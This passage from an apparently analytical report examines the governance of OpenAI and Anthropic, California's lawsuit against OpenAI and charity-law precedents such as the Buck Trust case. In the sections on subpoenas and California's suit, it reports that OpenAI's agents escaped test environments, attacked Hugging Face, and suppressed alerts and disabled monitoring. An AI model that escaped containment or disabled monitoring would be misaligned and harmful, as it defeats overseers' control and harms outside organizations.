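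The appointment changed the balance of the board only slightly. When the restructuring closed, one of the Foundation's eight directors did not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Counting Christiano, the Foundation then had eleven directors, two of whom were not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four colleagues who sat on both boards to reach a majority of six and, for example, replace a company director. Directors without company seats would hold a majority only if four of the other nine gave up theirs, or if the Foundation appointed eight more outsiders.

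Christiano's ability to sue may matter more than his vote. Under *Holt*, a charity's directors can sue their colleagues for abandoning its purpose, and the judge in Musk's case ruled that California's statute on who may bring such suits applies to OpenAI. A director who sits on both boards and sued over the company's conduct would often be challenging decisions he or she had helped make, a problem Kolter and Christiano would not have.

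### Promises that are harder to check

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not known to have identified any published report as the required one. The first report may not be late. It was due by 27 October 2026 if the year runs from the signing of the MOU, but if the company reports by calendar year, it could reasonably publish after December. Bonta's office could settle the question by asking for a copy.

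Some of the other promises concern private matters, such as directors' annual training and the company's regular meetings with the attorney general's staff. The promise to keep both headquarters in California appears to have held. In a consumer suit it brought in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office listed San Francisco as the Foundation's principal place of business.

The campaigners also object that OpenAI dropped safety from the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filing. The change reflects how OpenAI wants to describe itself, but it has little legal effect. The Foundation's binding purpose is still the one in its certificate of incorporation, and the company's directors have the same duties on safety and security as before.

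A more serious complaint from the campaigners is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams, the last of which, Preparedness, closed shortly before the break-in. They present the closures as following the restructuring, but by their own account the closures took place over roughly two years, so at least the earliest came before it. The closures still matter for the MOU because they leave the SSC with fewer specialists to borrow from the company. The campaigners also suggest that the Foundation has not given the SSC adequate resources, but they rely on doubts that Not For Private Gain raised in November 2025, only weeks after the agreement.

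### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The company promised to have written policies on conflicts of interest. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that those policies have a lot to cover. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. The American Bazaar reported the deal as worth $10 billion in a January 2026 headline.

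Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. In total he holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is the chief executive of Sierra, an official OpenAI partner.

The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing, but the stakes alone don't prove it. A director who discloses an interest and leaves the decision to disinterested colleagues has usually done what corporate law requires. Showing wrongdoing would require knowing who approved each contract and whether the price was fair, and the campaigners don't establish either.

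The company signs these contracts, not the charity, so the rules on transactions between a charity and its own directors don't directly apply. But if the company overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $260 million in value. The Foundation could sue on the company's behalf, but Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo all sit on the board that would decide whether to sue.

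D'Angelo's position is the most delicate of the three because he served on the SSC in November 2025. Halting an unsafe release might slow OpenAI's growth and reduce its demand for computing power, so a committee member who owns part of a computing supplier has a personal reason, perhaps a small one, to let the release proceed.

### Two subpoenas

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

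Delaware followed with its own investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. If the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is relying on consumer law, the investigation could lead to a suit much like California's, but if she is relying on her authority over charities, it could lead to the Court of Chancery and to questions about how the Foundation's directors used their control. As of early December she had not brought any known suit over the break-in. Fifteen other states have jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

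California's lawyers complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap doesn't prove concealment, since an agent can escape a test environment without harming anyone and a company might reasonably publish only the serious cases. But the state can't judge which incidents were serious without the details it says OpenAI refused to provide.

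The MOU requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. If OpenAI withheld details of the incidents, it may have broken that promise as well as resisting a subpoena. Bonta could ask a judge to enforce the promise without first proving that OpenAI's safety practices were unlawful.

However, better reporting to the state would probably not have stopped the break-in. The MOU gives the attorney general access to what OpenAI knows, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

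### California's suit

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, told the public that it strictly controlled those tests, and for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

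The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets the state act against a hazard to rights that many people share. It doesn't cite the Supervision Act, California's main statute on charities, or SB 53, the state's AI safety law. In their opening paragraphs, the lawyers describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and write about danger and deception, not a charity's departure from its purpose. Christopher Lamerdin, the deputy attorney general who questioned OpenAI about its charitable assets in 2024, isn't among the lawyers on the cover page, which is a small sign that a different team is running this case.

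The state could still use charity law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so it could rely on the Supervision Act without citing that act in the caption. A breach of an agreement such as the MOU is less certain to qualify as an unlawful practice.

The choice of law affects both what Bonta has to prove and what he can win.

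| Legal route | What the state must prove | What a judge can order |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An end to the practice, restitution, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant |
| Public nuisance | A hazard that interferes with rights many people share | Removal of the hazard, perhaps through stricter isolation of test systems |
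| Charity law | A breach of the directors' duties or a diversion of charitable assets | Return of assets to the charity, changes in how directors run it and, in serious cases, their removal |
| The MOU | A breach of a specific promise | Compliance with that promise |

Bonta had practical reasons to start with consumer law. To prove deception, he needs to show that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to mislead people. To win a case against the Foundation's directors, he would have to show that they failed in their duties, even though the business judgment rule protects them. He would also have to argue over whether California's or Delaware's standard applied. And a judge might ask what the charity had lost, because the Foundation's shares had risen in value since the restructuring.

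The nuisance claim is less certain. OpenAI could argue that the break-in is over and that a research program isn't a continuing hazard to the public. The state's best answer is the number of incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's later disclosures. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It then published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures help the state show that the danger continues. But AI companies may conclude that being candid about their failures will be used against them in court, which would be a bad result for a regulator who complains of secrecy.

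### The charity case that Bonta has not clearly brought

The facts California alleges would fit a charity case well. If the company's directors knowingly let growth come before safety, they broke the rule in its certificate that only the mission counts in such decisions. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his agreement would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but a year later his lawyers were alleging the opposite.

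To bring a charity case on those facts, Bonta would have to connect them to the directors. An engineer setting up a weak test environment would not be enough, but a director who read warnings about it and did nothing may have breached a director's duty. Internal messages and board papers would probably decide the matter, and the consumer suit could reveal them. Bonta can also wait, because his office has ten years to bring claims over charitable assets.

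The SSC would be central to such a case, but these agents escaped during testing, before any release, and the committee's power to stop a test is uncertain. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site Headwaters Wire, reports California's claim that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. If the SSC ordered that pause, it has more authority in practice than the MOU guarantees, but if management ordered it, the pause is not evidence that the Foundation controls safety.

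The Foundation also faces an awkward choice in the present suit. A parent organization isn't normally liable for a business just because it owns or controls it, so the state will have to show what the Foundation itself did or failed to do. The Foundation could say that the company ran the tests without its involvement, but that would support the critics who call its control illusory and invite Bonta to ask why its directors had neglected a power they promised to use. If the Foundation says instead that the SSC supervised the tests closely, it takes on more of the blame for how they went.

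### Who would pay the penalties

At $2,500 per violation, the amount of any penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each of the two defendants, the maximum is

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about its safety practices, and there were a million of them in California, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state has also asked for restitution and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could add much more.

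The Foundation would pay any fine out of charitable assets. A fine on an ordinary company reduces the wealth of its owners, who may then press for better management. The Foundation has no owners, and its directors wouldn't normally pay its fine themselves, so the loss would fall on the research and grants the money could have funded. A $2.5 billion penalty would equal a tenth of the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged to health and AI resilience, and it would go to public treasuries, which have no duty to spend it on either.

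OpenAI also made this argument in April 2026, when it told both attorneys general that Musk's claim for more than $100 billion would effectively cripple the Foundation, as The American Bazaar reported. California's penalties are unlikely to come near that scale, but the conflict is sharper in one respect because Bonta, the official responsible for protecting the Foundation's assets, is asking a judge to take some of them away.

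The state could reduce the harm by collecting from the company. The Foundation would still lose something as a shareholder, perhaps $600 million of a $2.5 billion penalty, but Microsoft and the other investors would bear the rest. Exempting the Foundation altogether would be harder to justify. Other businesses could then use a charitable parent to avoid penalties, and the attorneys general accepted the restructuring partly because the Foundation would control safety. Ordering the Foundation to staff the SSC properly would make more sense than fining it, because the money would then go toward the charity's purpose.

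In a charity case, a judge could order directors or business partners who had wrongly profited from the Foundation's property to repay those profits to the Foundation. If the directors had supervised badly but nobody had taken anything, there might be little to restore, and removing directors or ordering changes to the board would be more useful.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that since the break-in the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for finding and disclosing similar behavior. The spokesperson also promised to keep working with Bonta's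 office on industry-wide standards.

These steps could help OpenAI in court. A judge deciding whether to order changes will want to know which ones the company has already made, and an independent report is better evidence of that than a promise. The steps don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public before July, because being candid later doesn't make its earlier statements true. OpenAI has also urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The campaigners reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

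The point about other labs has some force under consumer law. If every leading company struggles to contain its agents, a single break-in looks less like recklessness and more like a limit of current methods. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but a risk can be foreseeable before anyone knows how to remove it. The comparison would help OpenAI much less under charity law. Its directors agreed to put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security, and a competitor's failure to contain its own models wouldn't excuse them for breaking that commitment.

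### The planned share offering

In June 2026, OpenAI filed a confidential draft registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hoodline (2026) reports that OpenAI said the filing gave it the option to go public. Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over consumer protection, according to Stan (2026). As of early December, OpenAI had not announced a confirmed date for an offering.

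The offering wouldn't automatically trigger the MOU's 21-day notice rule, because selling ordinary new shares to the public doesn't in itself change the company's mission, the Foundation's Class N rights or who controls the company. But companies usually rewrite their certificates before they go public, and investment banks may ask for changes that make the shares easier to sell. If the new certificate materially reduced the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to give notice.

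California's separate rule on asset sales would probably not help, because the Foundation might sell only a small part of its holding, or none. But Bonta can use the MOU's provision on timely information to ask for the terms now, without waiting for a formal notice.

In its May letter, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked the California attorney general to obtain an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the offering and to make sure the nonprofit gets what it is owed. A stock market price would show what the Foundation's shares are worth but not what the nonprofit gave up to get them, because the old right to profits above investors' caps no longer exists and so has no market price. The coalition is right to want the valuation before the offering, because a judge will be even less willing to revise the terms of the 2025 exchange once the public has bought shares.

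Going public would force OpenAI to disclose more, normally including its directors' interests in major transactions, its voting rights and the lawsuits against it. Investors and campaigners could then see how the board handled the Cerebras contract, and perhaps the terms of the Foundation's warrant. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before the offering, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The disclosures could come late, though, because under the SEC's usual practice a company that files confidentially needs to publish its registration statement only 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

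A listing would also dilute the Foundation. If its stake has already fallen to 22.3%, as Not For Private Gain estimated after the March 2026 fundraising, and the company issues new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged total, the Foundation would own about 20%. It would keep its power to appoint the company's directors, but removing a director it supported would take the votes of about 83% of the other shares, down from about 90% when the restructuring closed. The Foundation's directors would also see the financial cost of a safety decision immediately, because halting a major release could cut the company's market value by billions of dollars in a day.

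California's suit gives Bonta some bargaining power in the meantime. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to settle a case that threatens its profits and its research methods. In a settlement, he could ask for terms that a judge might never order under consumer law, including permanent staff for the SSC and a requirement that a majority of Foundation directors hold no seat on the company's board.

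## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a mission-bound owner that is not a charity

Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude and one of OpenAI's main rivals, also gives a body with a public mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trust holds a single share with no right to dividends or sale proceeds. It is not a charity, so attorneys general lack the authority over it that they have over the OpenAI Foundation.

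### A trust for a purpose

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of named people, and the aim need not be charitable. English courts traditionally refused to enforce noncharitable purpose trusts. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), the judge reasoned that a trust needs somebody who can ask a court to carry it out. Beneficiaries can do this for a private trust and the attorney general can do it for a charity, but nobody could do it for a trust with any other purpose. Delaware's trust code now permits such trusts and lets a person named in the trust's terms enforce them. If the terms name nobody, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

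An attorney general could argue that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a charity, but the argument would probably fail. Courts look at what a trust is for, not what its founders call it, and Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", sounds charitable. However, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic explains that the trust helps ensure that the company balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. One of those goals is stockholders' financial interests, and a charitable trust cannot have private profit as one of its purposes.

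### What the trust controls

The trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described a seven-seat board before the planned share offering, on which the trust filled four seats, ordinary shareholders two and preferred investors one.

The trust's appointees first became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the company announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined. They lost the majority in May, when another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned. By 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three trust appointees among six directors, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had the power to break ties.

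The trust has five trustees when full. Four were in office in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. They may not directly hold company stock.

They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but loops' account suggests it would do so indirectly. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust's directors could then vote against those actions.

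Under the October filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive one Class F share carrying 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. Public shareholders get the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders cannot agree, the share's votes split the way the public's do. The Class F share expires once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

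### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

According to the 2023 account, the trust agreement lets Anthropic sue to enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have an obvious reason to sue if the trustees choose directors who sacrifice too much profit, but much less reason if those directors sacrifice the mission. This check on the trustees therefore protects investors better than it protects the public.

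Outsiders could not read the agreement until October 2026, when Anthropic filed it as an exhibit to its S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Any changes made since 2023 would make the older account out of date.

The power to change the trust may matter more than the power to enforce it. The earlier *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. loops found no clause in the company's pre-offering certificate that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

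Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders will get Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters and which they lose if they leave for a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it, though neither the founders nor outside investors could do so alone.

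State attorneys general still have some power over Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, and California could bring a consumer protection suit like the one it brought against OpenAI. But neither action would let an official ask a court whether the trustees had been faithful to their purpose.

### What shareholders can do

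As at OpenAI, only shareholders can sue Anthropic's directors for misjudging the balance between profit and public benefit. The 2% minimum stake applies while Anthropic is private. Once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion in a story carried as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. At that price,

2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion,

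so listing the shares would cut the price of admission from $30 billion to $2 million. A small pension fund or a charity could then afford to sue.

Winning would be much harder, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it. The duty does more to let directors favor the public than to force them to. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

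Reuters reported that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's Class T share. But the new holder could choose directors who read those provisions narrowly.

Anthropic also reports on itself in a *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which ends with commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish one every year. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to what the report says, although Anthropic defines success and grades its own progress.

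### From a founder's pledge to a charitable asset

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the pledge as covering 80% of their wealth. The difference matters legally because, if the pledge covers wealth in general, a founder could fulfill it by selling shares and giving away cash, and no particular share would ever have to go to charity.

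The sums are very large. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a separate fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. At $1.5 trillion each share would be worth about $89, and 80% of the seven founders' holdings would come to

7 × 240 million × 80% × $89 ≈ $120 billion.

Suppose one founder intends to give away one of these $89 shares.

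| Stage | Who owns the share | Is it a charitable asset? | Who could enforce the promise or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge with no named recipient | The founder | No | Probably nobody |
| Signed promise to a named charity | The founder | The share is not, but the charity's right to it may be | The charity, or an attorney general if its directors neglected a valid claim |
| Transfer to a company the founder owns | That company | No | Nobody under charity law |
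| Completed gift to a charity | The charity | Yes | The charity's directors and the attorney general |
| Sale by the charity | The buyer | The sale proceeds are | The charity's directors and the attorney general |

A promise to make a gift is generally not binding, because the intended recipient has given nothing in return. Courts make exceptions for charities, especially those that have relied on the promise, for example by starting a building. But if the founder hasn't named a charity, no charity can have relied on the promise. Until the founder takes a legally binding step, they can sell the share, lose it to creditors or leave it to their children.

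The share becomes a charitable asset when the founder completes the gift, which requires an intention to give, delivery and acceptance. For stock, delivery normally happens when the share reaches the charity's own brokerage account or when the company's records show the charity as owner. An instruction to the founder's own broker is not enough. A founder could make the share a charitable asset sooner by declaring in writing that they hold it in trust for charity. If a founder died before completing the gift but left the share to charity in a will, an attorney general could protect the bequest while the estate was being settled.

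Which state supervises depends on the recipient, not on Anthropic. A Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco would answer to both Delaware and California, as the OpenAI Foundation does. If the founder used Fidelity Charitable, a Boston-based sponsor of donor-advised funds, the Massachusetts attorney general would be the main supervisor. Federal law would set no deadline for the fund to make grants.

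A founder could also choose a recipient that no attorney general supervises as a charity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan used a limited liability company for their giving pledge in 2015. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic described taking the same approach with 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion. Its Public Benefit Fund is a wholly owned limited liability company, a form Anthropic said it chose over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. But charity law would not stop a later board from changing the plans for the shares. Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its stock as dedicated to the "public good", and much of that is not yet charitable property.

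### Money without votes

The founders' gifts will not weaken their control. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the Class F share votes. Founders therefore have one less reason to delay giving, but the recipients will get wealth with little influence over the company.

According to Rijo, two irrevocable proxies give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that already own Anthropic shares. If the donors attached the proxies to the gifts, the charities never controlled the votes. If the charities signed the votes away later, their directors should be able to explain how that served the charitable purpose. The votes matter little while the founders hold 50.1%, but they could matter more once the Class F share expires.

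A charity that transfers its vote by proxy still owns its shares, so one with $2 million of listed stock could probably sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit. It would be an unusual plaintiff, because its own directors would have to serve a public purpose and answer to an attorney general. But a charity for malaria treatment would have to consider whether the suit helped people with malaria, and might reasonably decide that a higher share price would help them more.

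### Politics or no public enforcer

California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. An elected attorney general may care about jobs, as the opening of California's agreement with OpenAI suggests, or may attack an unpopular company to win votes. Anthropic's trustees do not face voters, and they choose their own successors. An attorney general who wants to influence Anthropic's mission has no charitable assets to investigate and no restructuring to delay.

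Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust has no financial reason to favor growth, because it has no economic stake in the company. Anthropic (2026) reports that the trustees hold no equity either. They can appoint a cautious director at no financial cost to the trust.

But independence from officials also means that nobody outside the company has a duty to act when the trustees do not. In one small example, the trustees left a board seat empty for at least four months and so did not use their power to appoint a majority, and the enforcers described in 2023 had little reason to complain. An attorney general could have demanded an explanation but might not have achieved much more, since the court in *Oberly* refused to remove Fred Kirby after he left required seats empty for eleven years.

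Public officials also won terms from OpenAI that its directors had not initially offered, including a return to nonprofit control. Anthropic's founders and investors wrote their terms without negotiating with public officials. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its members' backgrounds in health, security, economics and physics partly support that view.

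Anthropic could add an outside enforcer without turning the trust into a charity. Delaware law lets a purpose trust's terms name one, so the company could give a university or a panel of retired judges the right to sue the trustees and see their records. The founders and employees would also have to give up any power to remove that enforcer on their own.

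## Changing a charity's purpose: the Buck Trust and Queen of Angels Hospital

People who run a charity sometimes conclude that its money would do more good elsewhere. In two California disputes, charities tried to act on that conclusion and lost. In the Buck Trust case in the 1980s, a community foundation asked a court to let it spend an oil fortune outside the wealthy county the donor had meant it for. A decade earlier, a nonprofit corporation had leased out Queen of Angels Hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The OpenAI Foundation has a much broader purpose than either charity, so its directors can often change direction without asking a court.

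### An oil fortune for one county

Beryl Buck and her husband lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. His father had helped found the Belridge Oil Company, and she inherited the family's shares. She left the shares for the care of the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987), she signed five wills between 1961 and 1973. Each confined the money to Marin and named the San Francisco Foundation, which served Marin and four other counties, as the trustee that would choose the grants.

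Beryl Buck died in May 1975. Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*, put her bequest at $7.6 million.

| | Price per share | Value of her 69,156 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Trading range before the takeover | $85 to $126 | $5.9 million to $8.7 million |
| Value the tax authorities accepted | about $170 | $11.7 million |
| Sale to Shell in 1979 | $3,665 | $253.5 million |

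Shell paid more than 21 times the shares' tax value. The San Francisco Foundation knew the new value when it formally accepted the trust, which weakened its later claim that circumstances had changed unexpectedly.

The trust soon produced about $30 million a year for Marin County, or roughly $132 for each of its 227,000 residents. Marin was the second wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* reports that the foundation gave Marin three times as much as all its other counties combined. One $20,000 grant paid for a swimming coach at a homeowners' association with a members-only pool.

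### The case for spending elsewhere

Most community foundations have a variance power, a clause in their governing documents that lets the board alter a gift's purpose without going to court. The San Francisco Foundation's clause required a unanimous vote. In January 1984 its distribution committee voted four to two, with one abstention, in favor of changing the Buck Trust's purpose. Because the vote was not unanimous, the foundation petitioned the Superior Court in Marin to make the change under cy-près.

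The San Francisco Foundation proposed to spend only in Marin for three more years and then spend an unspecified part of the trust's income in its other four counties. It did not claim that Marin's needs had been met, or that the will was illegal or impossible to carry out. Its case therefore depended on whether spending the money in Marin had become "impracticable".

The foundation argued that the gift had turned out to be unexpectedly large and that restricting it to Marin was inefficient. John Simon, a Yale law professor, made the first argument. He wrote that foundations usually match the geographic reach of their giving to the size of their funds, as Buck thought she was doing. Because her actual gift was so far outside that pattern, he argued, a court should ask whether she would have wanted to share the windfall with Marin's neighbors.

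Her lawyer and neighbor, John Cook, answered that she would not. Cook, a co-trustee, said the Bucks had called the stock their "crown jewel", thought it worth far more than its trading price and told him to hold on to it. Marin County and its charities also opposed the petition. The opponents blamed any inefficiency on the foundation's own conflicts of interest and poor administration, not on the will (Tait 2015, *Charitable Gift Economy*).

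The inefficiency argument hurt the foundation badly because proving it required staff to testify that grants they had praised for years had achieved less than the money could have achieved elsewhere. Marin County's lawyer, Douglas Maloney, called the list of criticized grants a "hit list". The foundation's director, Martin Paley, later said he would have opposed the lawsuit if he had known it would require such testimony.

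The foundation's own records weakened its case. In January 1983 Paley had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income, and that he expected this to continue for at least five years. A few months later, a consultant hired by the foundation concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

### The attorney general and the ruling

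In 1980 the California attorney general's office warned of possible "charitable saturation" in Marin. It obtained a court order for annual reports and pressed for an independent study of the county's needs. By the time of the trial, it was arguing alongside Marin that the will should stand. Dale writes that most observers saw this as a reversal, although the office's staff said they had been consistent.

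The San Francisco Foundation still counts George Deukmejian, the attorney general in 1980, among the supporters of its petition. This claim seems to rest on the early warning, because Deputy Attorney General Yeoryios Apallas opposed any change at the trial. The Los Angeles Times article *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust* reports that Apallas declared Buck the only winner. The office's two positions are easier to reconcile than its critics allowed, because an official can ask whether a county has more charitable money than it can use and then oppose a petition that never alleges such a surplus.

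The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence of needs in other counties. Dale argues that this ruling was not fatal to the petition, though the press treated it that way. In his view, existing law was already too narrow for the foundation, and its lawyers had been counting on a higher court to widen it. They could have put the excluded evidence into a written offer of proof and appealed.

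In July the foundation dropped its petition and resigned as trustee, and the other main parties agreed not to pursue it or its staff for damages. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, including the foundation's. A group of 46 charities that hoped for a share of the trust's money refused to settle, so Thompson still had to rule.

On 15 August 1986 the judge denied the petition. He held that neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy makes a purpose impracticable, and found that Buck intended her money for Marin, however much it was worth. Nobody appealed. The ruling does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, so its influence comes from its reasoning and fame.

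The will required the trustees to spend the money in Marin but did not limit the benefits to Marin residents. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*, the settlement reserved 20% to 25% of the money for one to three major projects based in the county. The court chose an educational institute, an institute on alcohol and drug problems, and a center on aging, whose research can help people anywhere.

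The San Francisco Foundation describes this as the court's own version of cy-près, but it looks more like a generous reading of the will. Sare (2013), in *Changing Donor-Imposed Restrictions*, illustrates the difference with a bequest for "a soup kitchen" in a particular city. If the fund grows, its managers may be able to open several soup kitchens there without going to court. They probably could not open one in another city or pay for a homeless shelter.

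### Criticism and defense

Critics of the ruling thought it honored a dead donor's wishes by wasting money that living people needed. Jonathan Macey, a legal scholar whom Tait quotes, argued that letting donors dictate how their wealth is used after they die may be inefficient, because conditions will change in ways they did not foresee. Dissatisfaction with the case helped persuade the drafters of the Uniform Trust Code to add "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près in 2000. The Restatement of Trusts followed in 2003, and Delaware's statute also includes the word. Lopez calls the code's section on cy-près the most important revision of the power since the nineteenth century in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*.

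The change is limited, however, because the Restatement uses "wasteful" for funds that far exceed what the purpose needs, and a merely better use is not enough. Sare found little case law on what the word means. He thought courts might read it as a test of economic efficiency, or might apply it only to assets that had risen dramatically in value, and only to the surplus that the original purpose could not reasonably absorb.

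The San Francisco Foundation would probably have lost even under the newer rule, because its director and its consultant had both said, in effect, that Marin could use the money. A different trustee with a study showing a surplus might have won permission to spend part of the income in neighboring counties.

Defenders of the ruling worry more about trustees than about donors. Martin Morse Wooster asks in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *From My Cold, Dead Hands* why anyone would set up a foundation if later boards could do whatever they wanted with the money. He thinks the "wasteful" ground could lead to broad violations of donors' wishes. Dale, writing soon after the case, knew of no data on whether a looser rule would discourage giving.

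Later events support the defenders only in part. Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that the trust was worth about $450 million when the new foundation took it over in 1987, has since paid out more than $1 billion in Marin, and is still worth more than $1 billion. So the county could absorb the money, but these figures don't show whether the same grants would have done more good in Oakland, a question Thompson refused to consider.

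He was right to refuse under the law as it stood. Almost every restricted gift could do more good somewhere else, so a test of relative need would make almost every restriction temporary. The San Francisco Foundation had also accepted the trust knowing its terms and value, and could have declined it.

A charity has a stronger case for cy-près when it has too little money than when it has too much. The artist Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University in Tennessee 101 works of art on condition that it never sell them. The university later struggled to pay the $131,000 a year it cost to keep and show the collection. Tait reports that, after years of litigation, a court found that financial necessity had made the conditions impossible to meet and approved Fisk's plan to share the collection with an Arkansas museum, which had offered $30 million for a half interest.

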